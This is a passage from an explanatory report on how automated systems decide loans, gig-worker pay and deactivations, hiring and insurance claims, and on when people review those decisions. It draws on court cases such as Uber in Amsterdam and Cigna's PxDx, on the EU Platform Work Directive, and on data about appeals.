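Lenders also faced an extreme backlog, and the money could run out, as it did within two weeks in April 2020. Human preferences about whom to serve first therefore had unusually large effects. In normal times, a slow employee might delay a small firm's loan by some weeks rather than make the firm miss out on it.

Neither this study nor Blattner and Nelson's tested language-model agents, so applying the findings to them is an extrapolation. An agent that reads bank statements would do the kind of work that helped small firms in the pandemic. It could also ask applicants for information that their credit files lack, which is the most promising way to reduce noise. But if the agent decides who is too risky, it would have to rely on the same thin files as any other lender. The language models' estimates of their own accuracy, discussed in an earlier section, were also badly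 wrong for some types of loan application, so a lender shouldn't assume that an agent will identify which applicants need an underwriter.

### A refusal worth €10 a month

In Austria, a mobile-phone company refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet found CK not creditworthy. If cases were prioritized for human review by the money at stake, a contract this small would be near the bottom of the queue. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the dispute in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

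The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal effects on a person or affect them "similarly significantly". Its preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example and sets no minimum amount. In 2023, the court held that a scoring company can itself be making the automated decision when it assesses someone's credit, according to CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*. The law firm Pinsent Masons considers that refusing CK a contract counted as a legal effect.

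The judgment is weaker authority on small sums than it first appears. Nobody asked the court whether losing a €10 contract is significant enough for the rules to apply, and it answered the questions before it on the basis that they did. The low price didn't keep this refusal outside the law's protection, but the case doesn't settle the point for other cheap contracts.

CK also had reason to suspect a mistake. The score Dun & Bradstreet disclosed to her showed very good credit, which contradicted the assessment behind the refusal. The company told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and claimed the rest was a trade secret.

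The court decided that CK was entitled to an explanation of which personal data the company had used and how. A formula wouldn't be enough, because she couldn't be expected to understand it, but the company could instead tell her how different data would have changed the result. A company that claims the information is secret must show it to the data-protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) points out that consumers therefore still have no automatic right to see such information.

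An Austrian court had already ruled in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet hadn't given CK a proper explanation. The European court ruled more than five years later and sent the case back to a court in Vienna to decide what the company had to tell her.

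## At work, whose pay, shifts and jobs are decided without a person?

The software behind a delivery app can make several decisions about each courier in an hour, while a lender may make one about a customer in a year. The software selects which orders to offer, calculates their pay and, at some companies, shuts off the courier's account. This is a form of algorithmic management, which the OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* defines as using technology to automate, fully or partly, tasks that human managers traditionally did.

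The best-documented cases of software dismissing people come from these apps. They date mostly from 2018 to 2023 and concern scoring and monitoring systems, not language-model agents. There is much less evidence on salaried staff. The strongest evidence on AI agents comes from a hiring experiment that turned out well for the applicants.

### What employers automate, and for whom

Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries for the OECD and published the results in 2025. The survey covered 15 tools of three kinds. Instruction tools allocate shifts, tasks or clients. Monitoring tools track things like working speed, location or the tone of phone calls. Evaluation tools set targets, rank workers, or reward and punish performance. For each kind, the table gives the share of managers whose firms had at least one such tool.

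| | Any tool | Instruction | Monitoring | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 90% | about 90% | about 90% | about 90% |
| France, Germany, Italy and Spain | 79% | 69% | 67% | 35% |
| Japan | 40% | 25% | 32% | 11% |

These figures count firms that have a tool, not decisions that software makes alone. A firm counts as an adopter even if a supervisor rewrites the rota that its software drafts. Many of the tools don't use AI. Firms seem warier of automating adverse decisions. Across all six countries, 14 percent of firms had tools for sanctioning poor performance, while 23 percent had them for rewarding good performance.

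The OECD's summary doesn't break the results down by the rank of the workers the tools manage. It also reflects the views of managers, who use the tools. Sixty percent of them thought the tools improved their decisions, partly by giving them more autonomy. But 28 percent of those whose firms used the tools said it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision.

The list of tools suggests who is most exposed. Software that allocates shifts or measures working speed matters more to a warehouse picker than to the finance director. The Batch's *When Algorithms Manage Humans* reports that documents The Verge obtained in 2019 showed Amazon used algorithms to track productivity in its warehouses and fired workers who fell short. Other tools, such as those that monitor emails or set targets, can affect office staff just as easily.

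Hourly pay also gives software more chances to make a mistake. Suppose payroll software underpays 1 percent of shifts and 1 percent of monthly salary payments. An hourly worker with 250 shifts a year can expect two or three errors in that time, while a salaried colleague with 12 payments can expect one about every eight years. If each error on a shift costs the hourly worker an hour's pay of $18, the loss is about $45 a year, and each error is too small to reach any plausible money threshold for human review.

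### Small decisions about couriers' pay

Human Rights Watch's *The Gig Trap* (2025) covers seven US platforms: Uber, Lyft, DoorDash, Instacart, Shipt, Favor and Amazon Flex. It draws on interviews with 95 workers and a survey of 127 workers in Texas. All the platforms except Amazon Flex set pay with algorithms that workers can't inspect and that often change. After subtracting expenses and the cost of benefits an employer would normally provide, the median worker in the survey earned $5.12 an hour. Forty-four of the 127 said they couldn't cover a $400 emergency.

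Shipt, a grocery-delivery company, averages each worker's latest 50 customer ratings and offers the best-paying orders to those with the highest averages. Elizabeth S., a Shipt shopper in Michigan, received two ratings of four stars out of five in September 2023. If her other 48 ratings were perfect, her average would have fallen only to 4.96, or to 4.98 without the lowest rating, which Shipt says it excludes. She told Human Rights Watch that she then earned less than $150 on a Sunday, when she would typically have made $200. Shipt rejected her appeal against one of the ratings.

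A deployer that ranks decisions one at a time would never have a person review these. A courier who isn't offered a particular order loses a few dollars at most and may not know the order existed. The loss becomes visible only in a week's earnings. Another Shipt worker got one star from a customer because the store had run out of many items. She needed two weeks to recover and fell behind on her car payments.

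A better rule could help here, but more reviewers would hardly make a difference. In May 2022, Instacart stopped giving its highest-rated workers first pick of orders and gave everyone with a rating of at least 4.7 the same priority, so one customer's low rating mattered much less. But two months later, the company began to favour those who had also completed the most deliveries, which disadvantages people who work part-time or for several apps.

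Automated systems sometimes lack the reason behind the data. In 2020, a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo had unlawfully penalised riders because its system reduced their access to shifts after they missed work, even if they had been ill or on strike (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). A supervisor could have asked why a rider was absent. But supervisors can also give the best shifts to their friends, and the evidence on pandemic loans suggests that automation can reduce that kind of favouritism. Customer ratings are a poor substitute for a supervisor's judgement if the customers are prejudiced.

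### Amazon Flex and the cost of investigating

Amazon Flex drivers are independent contractors who deliver packages in their own cars. In Bloomberg's *Fired by Bot at Amazon* (2021), some said algorithms had dismissed them by email although they had done nothing wrong. Drivers blamed locked gates, bad weather and poor-quality selfies, according to Ars Technica's *Amazon is using algorithms with little human intervention to fire Flex workers* (2021).

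In Bloomberg's account, a former manager said Amazon knew the software would make mistakes and attract bad publicity, but considered it unnecessarily expensive to deal with these problems as long as drivers were easy to replace. Amazon appears to have used the replaceability argument described in the section on money thresholds.

Amazon disputes the account. A spokesperson told The Batch that human managers review drivers the system flags for poor performance, and that an algorithm doesn't make the final decision. In May 2025, Amazon told Human Rights Watch that it does not use automated technology to terminate Flex drivers and that "there is always a human involved." Bloomberg's main sources on the company's reasoning were former employees, who may have had grievances or known only part of the operation. Their account also does not include the number of mistaken dismissals.

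Both accounts could be largely true. A manager might approve every dismissal but look only at the figures that triggered the flag. Juan D., a Flex driver in Houston, told Human Rights Watch that he started an hour late because the warehouse was running behind, then couldn't reach one address. Amazon lowered his standing from "Fair" to "At-Risk", the level at which drivers can lose their accounts. Emailing an explanation made no difference. A manager who saw only a late route and an undelivered package would have had no reason to override the software.

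### Uber's symbolic reviewers

A Dutch court examined this kind of human involvement after four Uber drivers took the company to court. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, Uber had notified the drivers, without any personal contact, that it was deactivating their accounts for fraud, and they lost much of their income. The drivers asked for the personal data and reasoning behind the decisions. Uber refused, and argued that its employees had been involved.

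On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected that argument. It looked at what Uber's reviewers actually did and concluded that their reviews were only a symbolic act, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*. The court also held that Uber couldn't cite trade secrets to withhold information that would explain the decisions. Three of the four drivers won, but the fourth hadn't sufficiently shown that Uber was wrong to refuse the request, according to the law firm BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*.

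The case was about access to information. The court did not decide whether the drivers had committed fraud, so we can't count them as victims of mistaken dismissals. The case matters because the court ruled that Uber could not avoid the GDPR's restrictions on automated decisions just by including an employee in the process.

The Dutch data-protection authority imposed a much larger penalty in August 2026, fining Uber €825 million. The authority found that between 2018 and 2022, Uber had automatically suspended drivers whom it suspected of fraud or whose customer ratings were too low, and that persistently low ratings could lead to permanent deactivation. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that the investigation followed complaints from 171 French drivers. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful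 automated decision-making* cites the GDPR's restrictions on automated decisions and its duty to inform people about how their data is used.

Reports differ on how much human review there was. Xinhua describes it as inadequate, while Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, says there was none. Uber is appealing.

### How many deactivated workers had done nothing wrong?

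Forty of the 127 Texas workers in Human Rights Watch's survey said a platform had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of the 40 said the company eventually cleared them. A third of the 40 never received an explanation, and more than a third couldn't work out how to appeal.

This sample is small, and Human Rights Watch did not select it at random. People with a grievance may have been more willing to take part, which would exaggerate the problem. But people permanently removed from a platform may have left this kind of work and missed the survey, and some wrongly deactivated workers probably gave up before anyone cleared them. Human Rights Watch says its results don't apply to platform workers in general.

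Even a much better survey would allow two different descriptions of the same system. Suppose software flags 1,000 of a platform's 100,000 drivers in a month, and 450 of them are innocent. The company can accurately say that it wrongly flagged fewer than one in 200 innocent drivers, while a driver who has just lost an account can accurately say that 45 percent of such decisions are wrong. The second figure is the relevant one for deciding whether to review dismissals.

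A wrong deactivation can do lasting damage even if the company soon corrects it. Favor, a Texan delivery company, deactivated Lucy M. in November 2020 because it believed she had failed to complete a delivery. She sent photographs and location data to prove she had completed it, and Favor reinstated her after a week. Favor was her only source of income, so by then she had fallen behind on her rent.

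One automated decision can also lead to another. Shipt told Sandra C. she had been late for more than 10 percent of her deliveries, although screenshots showed one late delivery out of more than 60 that month. She took an online course because it seemed easier than appealing. Shipt then deactivated her because it had no record that she had finished the course, and she had to take it twice more. She estimates she lost hundreds of dollars that week.

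Identity checks also cause errors, probably for some groups of workers more than others. Some platforms compare a worker's selfie with the photograph on file. In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that commercial face-verification algorithms more often failed to recognise darker-skinned people and women. A British union has documented at least 35 Uber drivers who apparently lost their accounts because of such failures.

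The best evidence of how often human review corrects these mistakes would be reinstatement rates from a place where the law requires a person to examine every deactivation. Figures from voluntary appeals cover only the workers who understood the process and persisted. Human Rights Watch's survey measures neither rate. It also has no comparison group of salaried employees, so it can't be used to estimate how much more often platforms wrongly dismiss drivers than their own office staff.

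### AI interviews for entry-level jobs

The best experiment on AI agents and low-ranking workers found that applicants benefited. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment company filling entry-level customer-service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, one with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. In every case, human recruiters evaluated the interview and a standardised test, then decided whether to make an offer.

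The company received 70,884 applications for 48 postings, and the researchers randomised 67,056 of them. The review *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) reports that 53,660 of these went directly to one type of interviewer and provide the main comparison. Applicants whom the AI interviewed were 12 percent more likely to get an offer, and the numbers who started work and who stayed for at least a month both rose by 18 percent, the opposite of what professional recruiters had predicted.

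The 12 percent is a relative increase, so if human interviews led to 100 offers, AI interviews with the same number of applicants would lead to 112. Job starts rose more than offers, so people with an offer were about 5 percent more likely to start the job. Since starts and one-month retention rose by the same proportion, the additional recruits don't seem to have left unusually quickly.

According to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, nearly four in five applicants who had a choice picked the AI interviewer, perhaps because it was convenient. But technical glitches disrupted about 7 percent of AI interviews, and applicants found the agent much less natural than a person.

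The experiment may overstate the effect of a company switching entirely to AI interviews. If PSG's clients had a fixed number of places to fill, some of the extra offers to AI-interviewed applicants may otherwise have gone to applicants interviewed by humans. The study also covers only one recruitment company, one country and one kind of job.

More importantly, the AI gathered information and a person made every decision, so this wasn't a stakes-tiered rule. In a more recent version of the study, Jabarian and Henkel describe the agents as "information-collection technologies". eWeek reports that recruiters needed about twice as long to review the AI's interviews as human-led ones, so some of the time PSG saved on interviewing went into the decisions. An employer that used the same agent to reject applicants automatically would spend less, but this experiment wouldn't support doing so.

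Results from a more automated process are less encouraging. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* describes a 2026 audit by Galdón-Clavell of a seven-stage, partly automated system at a public employment service. The audit covered about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies from 2017 to 2022. It found disparities between groups at particular salary levels and ages, although overall results looked equal. The records lacked candidates' qualifications and employers' later decisions, so the audit couldn't establish whether the software, the staff or the data caused the disparities.

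### Leave, expenses and approval by rank

Most employee requests concern much smaller matters than dismissal. Agents can now handle expense claims and IT tickets, as the Ramp and Dayos examples in the first section show. The two companies' figures are totals for all staff, so we can't tell from them whether a receptionist's ticket reaches an engineer as often as a director's, or whether the agent makes more mistakes with one than the other.

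An agent can treat ranks differently without knowing anyone's rank. In an invented company, an agent grants leave automatically if enough colleagues will be at work, and otherwise refuses it. The warehouse has 22 people on each shift and needs at least 20, so the agent refuses the third person who asks for the same day, even if that person's child has an operation then. The marketing department has no minimum, so the agent approves every request there. The rule is the same for all employees, but only warehouse staff are refused leave.

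Many of those refusals would be correct, because the warehouse needs 20 people. The company could reduce the harm by letting the agent approve leave but sending each refusal to a supervisor, who could ask about the reason or find someone willing to swap. This rule would give warehouse workers more human attention than marketing staff without mentioning rank.

As the first section noted, there is little evidence about the reverse arrangement, in which a senior employee's request goes to a person because of their seniority. Needing a person's approval can also be a disadvantage. A junior employee may have to wait three days for a manager to approve a $30 taxi fare, while the agent pays a vice-president's claim at once. To find out who is worse off, a company would have to compare refusals, delays and later corrections at each pay grade, not just the share of cases that reached a person.

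### What European law now requires for dismissals

About 43 million people in the European Union work through apps. The Platform Work Directive, which the EU adopted in 2024, sets rules for the platforms' automated decisions about these workers, including the self-employed. It is a kind of tiered rule, but it ranks decisions by how much they could harm the worker instead of how much the platform could lose.

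| Decision | Who may make it | What the platform must give the worker |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting, suspending or ending an account or contract | A person | Written reasons, by the day it takes effect |
| Refusing to pay for completed work, or deciding contractual status or another essential aspect of the working relationship | Software, unless the harm is equivalent to the row above | Written reasons, by the day it takes effect |
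| Other decisions by an automated decision-making system | Software, with the same exception | An explanation, which may be oral |

In all three cases, the worker can ask the platform to review the decision and must get a substantiated reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform has to correct it or, where that isn't possible, pay compensation.

The directive also requires platforms to employ enough people to oversee their automated systems, so that oversight isn't merely symbolic. Those people must have the competence, training and authority to override a decision, and platforms can't dismiss or discipline them for doing so. At least every two years, platforms must evaluate how automated decisions affect workers and involve workers' representatives in the evaluation.

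The article that reserves dismissals for "a human being" doesn't specify how carefully that person must examine the case. A manager who confirms a hundred deactivations in an hour might comply with its wording, although a court could look at the facts, as the one in Amsterdam did. A platform could also leave a courier's account open but send the courier hardly any orders. Whether this counts as a decision of "equivalent detriment", which a person would have to make, may depend on how severe and deliberate it is.

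Platforms can reasonably object that requiring a person to approve even a temporary suspension will sometimes be dangerous. If a passenger reports an assault at 3 a.m., the company should immediately stop the driver from accepting another ride, before anyone has investigated. To do that lawfully, it will need somebody on duty at night to approve the suspension.

For most deactivations, however, a proper review seems fairly cheap. In the earlier example, the platform flags 1,000 of its 100,000 drivers each month. If each review takes half an hour, the platform needs 500 hours of work a month, or about three full-time employees. At $30 an hour, that costs $15,000 a month, or 15 cents for each driver on the platform. Reviewing every order that the software offers or withholds would be far too expensive, so it makes sense for the law to require people to decide dismissals and let software handle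 ordinary dispatching.

### After the December 2026 deadline

A directive generally takes effect through national laws, and member states had until 2 December 2026 to pass them. Only four met the deadline, according to Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli had counted only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, based on the countries listed with a Hungarian news report by Haász (2026), *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*.

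About half of the other countries were debating legislation at the start of December, and eight, including Germany and Denmark, hadn't published a draft. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) reports that on the day of the deadline, the European Commission urged governments to adopt the rules "swiftly, fully and effectively". The Commission can take late countries to the EU's Court of Justice, which in 2025 fined Germany €34 million over a delayed law to protect whistle-blowers. Stawiska reports that unions also worry that countries may use the new legislation to weaken existing labour law.

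Workers in the late countries are still protected by the GDPR, which applies throughout the EU and is the law under which the Dutch authority fined Uber. But these workers may have to wait for the directive's more specific guarantees, such as written reasons on the day of a dismissal and a reply within two weeks. The 171 French drivers complained about practices dating back to 2018, and the fine came in 2026.

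The directive also covers only platform work. In September 2026, Germany's upper house of parliament asked the government to present a bill, but the government doesn't currently plan to extend the rules to other kinds of work, according to Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026). An app courier delivering a parcel would then have the right to a human decision under the new law, while a warehouse employee who packed it would have to rely on the GDPR and ordinary employment law.

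## Who can still reach a human, by privilege or by appeal?

When a rule leaves small cases to software, some people still get a human decision. Staff handle a few people's cases from the start because those people matter to the organisation. Others reach a human by complaining or appealing after the software has decided. Both routes tend to favour people with status, time or help, so two people who suffer the same mistake can end up with different results.

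Most of the evidence on these routes to a human is about scoring systems and simple matching rules, not language-model agents. The newest case, a trial of AI in the US Medicare programme, may involve language models, but little is publicly known about the software.

### Analog privilege

In *Analog Privilege*, the legal scholar Lévesque uses the title phrase for the unearned ability to avoid an AI system and deal with a person instead. In her example, child-welfare software in the United States counts Medicaid-funded mental health care as a sign that parents may mistreat their children. Richer families who pay a private therapist for the same conditions never appear in the data, though no rule exempts them.

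One objection is that elites also pay for automation. Automated border checks began as a perk for airlines' most valued frequent flyers, and travellers can now join by passing a background check and paying a $100 fee. Lévesque therefore separates systems that help the people in them from those that harm them. The table adds an example to each of her four combinations.

| | Beneficial system | Detrimental system |
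|---|---|---|
| Included | Power: a frequent flyer chooses the automated border gate | Vulnerability: a family on Medicaid can't avoid the child-welfare software |
| Excluded | Vulnerability: a traveller can't afford the fee | Power: a family pays a private therapist and stays out of the data |

Analog privilege is in the bottom-right cell. The person has a choice in both cells marked "power", but only one of those choices leads to a human.

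It is hard to decide whether a system is beneficial or detrimental overall. An agent that pays refunds instantly benefits customers whose claims it approves and harms those it wrongly refuses, and nobody knows in advance which group they'll be in. Lévesque acknowledges such cases, but thinks that systems with both effects tend to do harm overall. The evidence in earlier sections is more mixed. Automated lenders reached Black-owned firms that conventional banks had turned away, and most applicants for call-centre jobs picked an AI interviewer when they had the choice.

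She also accepts that AI can be fairer than the people it replaces, and that analog privilege may cut across class. For example, a lawyer hoping to make partner may have to put up with software that monitors her productivity. The article is a conceptual argument, so it doesn't estimate how many people have this privilege or how much they gain from it. But four companies are known to have kept formal lists of people who got better treatment.

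### Lists of important people

The three big US credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, collect records of people's debts and sell reports on them to lenders. *Automated Injustice Redux* (Wu, Best and Mancini, 2019) cites a 2012 Federal Trade Commission study that found verified errors in one in five consumers' reports. One in 20 consumers had errors serious enough to get them denied a loan or charged more for it.

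In 2011, the New York Times reported that the bureaus kept lists of celebrities, politicians, judges and other influential people. If someone on a list disputed an entry, employees in the United States helped fix it. Everyone else went through a mostly automated process.

The National Consumer Law Center, where Wu and colleagues work, described that process in 2009. A worker, often at a contractor abroad, reduced the complaint to a two- or three-digit code and sent it to the lender that had supplied the disputed information. Four or five codes covered more than 80 percent of disputes. The worker didn't examine documents, call the consumer or use any judgement. The lender typically checked that the code matched its own records, which were often the source of the mistake, and the bureau accepted the lender's answer.

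The bureaus' finances help explain both lanes. Lenders pay for credit reports, and consumers can't take their business elsewhere, so a wrong entry about an ordinary person costs a bureau very little. A wrong entry about a senator or a judge could bring a hearing or bad publicity. The senator's dispute is therefore worth an employee's time under the deployer's calculation in the section on money thresholds, even if the ordinary borrower stands to lose a mortgage.

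Regulators have since tried to improve the dispute process for ordinary consumers. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency, began to supervise the credit bureaus, and in 2015 the bureaus agreed to reforms in a settlement with more than 30 state attorneys general. Wu and colleagues found in 2019 that the bureaus still accepted lenders' answers even when consumers had sent court judgments or police reports that contradicted them. Their evidence comes from lawsuits and complaints, so it shows that the problem persisted but not how common it was. Recent public evidence on the lists is scarce.

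Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had a similar arrangement for posts. In 2021, the Wall Street Journal revealed a programme called cross-check, which gave millions of politicians, celebrities and other prominent users an extra layer of review before Meta removed anything they posted. This kind of special moderation is one of Lévesque's main examples.

In December 2022, the Oversight Board, which Meta created and funds to review its moderation, published its findings on cross-check, Meta's programme for giving some posts a second review. Meta had said the programme was meant to protect human rights, but the board concluded that Meta had apparently designed it more to serve its business interests. Reviewing some posts twice is still sensible, because Meta was then trying to enforce its rules about 100 million times a day, and even 99 percent accuracy would have meant a million daily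 mistakes.

Meta took more than five days on average to decide on posts by listed users, and generally left the posts up in the meantime. The privilege could harm victims of a celebrity's abusive post, who had to wait longer for Meta to take it down, and ordinary users, who faced more mistaken removals than listed ones.

Meta agreed in 2023 to adopt 26 of the board's 32 recommendations at least in part, but it refused to label the listed accounts publicly. In January 2025, it said it had started using language models for a second opinion on some posts before acting against them. This may give ordinary users some of the extra checking that prominent users got, though from a machine. Outsiders would need error rates for both listed and unlisted users to tell whether the gap has closed.

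### What appeals correct

People without a place on a list can appeal. How much this helps depends on two shares:

uncorrected errors = errors × (1 − share appealed × share of those corrected)

Suppose software makes 100 wrong decisions about office workers and 100 about temporary workers. The office workers appeal 30 and the temps appeal five, and 80 percent of appeals succeed in both groups. The company then corrects 24 errors for the office workers and four for the temps, which leaves 76 and 96 uncorrected. The temps end up with more errors even though the software and the staff who hear the appeals are equally accurate for both groups.

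The temps would gain more from appealing more often than from better appeal decisions. Appealing twice as often would get them four more corrections, compared with only one more if every appeal succeeded.

Some of the best data on appeals come from US health insurance. They cover all denials, whether software or a person made them, so they are evidence about appeals, not AI. Many concern Medicare Advantage, in which the government pays private insurers to cover people who are over 65 or disabled. These insurers require approval before treatment (prior authorization) for many expensive services. In 2024, they wholly or partly denied 4.1 million requests, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of the denials, and 80.7 percent of those appeals succeeded at least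 in part.

If wrong denials had the same appeal and success rates as denials in general, appeals would leave about 91 percent of the errors in place (1 − 0.115 × 0.807 = 0.907).

*Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), by the health-policy research organisation KFF, also covers the private plans that people buy on HealthCare.gov. The denials it counts came after treatment, when the patient or doctor asked the insurer to pay. Customers appealed at least 262,982 of about 85 million denied claims from doctors and hospitals in their plans' networks, and insurers upheld 66 percent of the denials they reconsidered. The table compares these results with other US figures. Its row on skilled nursing comes from *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), by the US health department's Office of Inspector General.

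| Type of denial | Appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Share of all denials reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, all requests (2024) | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% |
| Medicare Advantage, skilled nursing facilities (June 2024) | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| HealthCare.gov plans, in-network claims (2024) | 0.3% | 34% | 0.1% |
| Traditional Medicare, ambulance journeys (2022) | 19.6% | 26.3% | 5.2% |
| Traditional Medicare, medical equipment (2022) | 1.5% | 63.9% | 1.0% |

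A low appeal rate doesn't always mean people are giving up money they're owed. Some of the HealthCare.gov denials were for duplicate claims or services the plan didn't cover, and appealing those was usually pointless.

### Why a high success rate doesn't reveal the error rate

The 80.7 percent applies only to denials that were appealed, so it doesn't show how often insurers wrongly deny requests overall. People who appeal probably have stronger cases, more determined doctors or more at stake than those who don't.

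Out of every 1,000 Medicare Advantage denials in 2024, people appealed 115 and won 93 of the appeals. If appeals always reach the right answer, between 93 and 978 of the denials were wrong, depending on how many of the 885 unappealed denials were correct. The number could also be below 93. KFF notes that some successful appeals may have supplied documents missing from the original request. In those cases, the insurer may have been right to refuse at first.

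A random sample of denials gives a much better estimate of how many were wrong than the success rate of appeals does. For HHS Office of Inspector General's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), coding experts and doctors re-examined 250 randomly chosen denials from 15 of the largest insurers, all issued in one week of June 2019. They estimated that 13 percent of denied requests met Medicare's rules. In the same year, more than 80 percent of appeals succeeded.

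Combining the two sources also gives a rough estimate of how many wrong denials were corrected on appeal. In 2019, people appealed 7.5 percent of denials. Out of 1,000 denials, about 130 were wrong, people appealed 75, and insurers reversed about 60. If all 60 reversals corrected wrong denials, about 70 of the 130 errors remained, or 54 percent. If only 20 did, and the other 40 came after people sent missing documents, about 110 errors remained, or 85 percent.

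With the overall appeal rate of 7.5 percent, the formula would put the share of errors left uncorrected at 94 percent. The true share was probably lower, because people are more likely to appeal when the insurer is wrong. Even on the most favourable reading, more than half the errors were left uncorrected. These estimates are approximate because the sample covered a single week, while the appeal figures cover all Medicare Advantage insurers for the whole year.

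Appeal success rates also vary too much between services to be a general measure of accuracy. They ranged from 26 percent for ambulance journeys in traditional Medicare to 95 percent for skilled nursing in Medicare Advantage. A 95 percent reversal rate is still a good reason to investigate, because it's hard to see how missing paperwork or selective appeals could explain nearly all of it.

Insurers also denied 40 percent of skilled-nursing requests from people who already lived in a nursing home, compared with 11 percent of requests from everyone else. Some insurers said these residents could return to their nursing home and get occasional nursing care there, according to *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage*, a statement from LeadingAge, a trade association for care providers. That is a reasonable answer for some residents, so the gap doesn't prove that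 the additional denials were mistakes. A review of randomly selected denials from both groups would be far better evidence than their appeal results.

Winning an appeal doesn't undo the delay, either. These appeals took six days on average, and 17 percent took ten days or more, while the patient typically waited in a hospital bed. Similarly, a courier whom an app reinstates after a week still has to pay rent without that week's earnings.

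### Cigna's denials of small claims

The insurer Cigna used software to deny small claims on which it had previously spent no employee time. A former executive told ProPublica, for a 2023 investigation, that Cigna used to pay many low-cost claims without question. A denial normally needed a nurse and a doctor, and could cost a few hundred dollars to process, as much as the medical test being claimed.

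Cigna's solution was PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis"), a list of cheap tests and treatments and the diagnoses that justify each one. If the codes on a claim match the list, the software approves payment. If they don't, the claim joins a batch of denials for a company doctor to sign. One former Cigna doctor said signing 50 took ten seconds. In two months of 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At 15 minutes each, they would have taken 75,000 hours.

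Cigna's list was a money-tiered rule in practice, because it selected cheap procedures and their claims got almost no human attention. The software matches codes and is far simpler than a language-model agent. As with Robodebt, automation made it worthwhile to pursue sums that had been too small to bother with. In 2014, Cigna was paying every claim for a nerve test without review. It estimated that adding the test to the list would lead to 17,800 denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial, and it went on to add the test.

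One internal document predicted that only 5 percent of people would appeal. Even if every appeal succeeded, 95 percent of the errors would have stood, assuming people appealed wrong denials at the same rate as other denials. Nick van Terheyden appealed after Cigna called his $350 blood test unnecessary, although it had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. A second company doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden had no earlier record of the deficiency. An outside reviewer ruled in his favour seven months after the test. Most patients would have found it harder to argue with the company's reasoning than van Terheyden, who is a doctor.

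Cigna called the story biased and incomplete. In its published reply, Cigna (2023) said that PxDx covers about 50 procedures, such as chemical peels and vitamin D tests, and that its denials make up less than 1 percent of all claims. Cigna also said that the review happens after treatment, so nobody loses care. In another version of the reply, Cigna added that the software pays 94 percent of the claims it checks and doesn't use AI or algorithms.

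The strongest part of this defence is that a doctor's office can correct the diagnosis code and resubmit the claim. Many errors may be fixed that way without an appeal, so 5 percent could badly understate how often Cigna corrected mistakes. Automatic payment also gets money to doctors faster. Cigna says most patients pay nothing extra after a denial, because doctors in its network shouldn't bill them. The doctor's practice then loses the money, and patients of doctors outside the network may still get a bill, as van Terheyden did. Cigna hasn't published the share of PxDx denials that were wrong, a figure that would matter more than any of these.

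Patients sued Cigna in 2023, and a federal judge in California let part of the case proceed at the end of March 2025. The health plans required a medical director to decide whether care was necessary, and Cigna argued that its doctors met this requirement by using the software. The judge disagreed that an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). A Dutch court had reasoned similarly about Uber's reviewers.

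The judge dismissed the plaintiffs' claims that Cigna owed them benefits but allowed them to try again, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025). He also dismissed three of the plaintiffs because, by Cigna's account, its PxDx software hadn't handled their insurance claims. Evidently even people who sue can struggle to tell whether software made the decision.

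No court has yet decided whether Cigna broke the law. Two named plaintiffs remained in August 2026, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Under the proposed schedule, the two sides would argue until March 2027 about whether those plaintiffs can represent other patients. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

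### Medicare's AI trial

Traditional Medicare, in which the government pays for treatment directly, has rarely required prior authorization. On 1 January 2026, it began testing wider use of prior authorization in six states through a trial called WISeR, which covers 13 services that officials consider prone to waste or fraud. Some, such as implanted nerve stimulators, are expensive, so WISeR isn't a money-tiered rule. Private companies assess the requests with AI, and a human clinician must review every denial.

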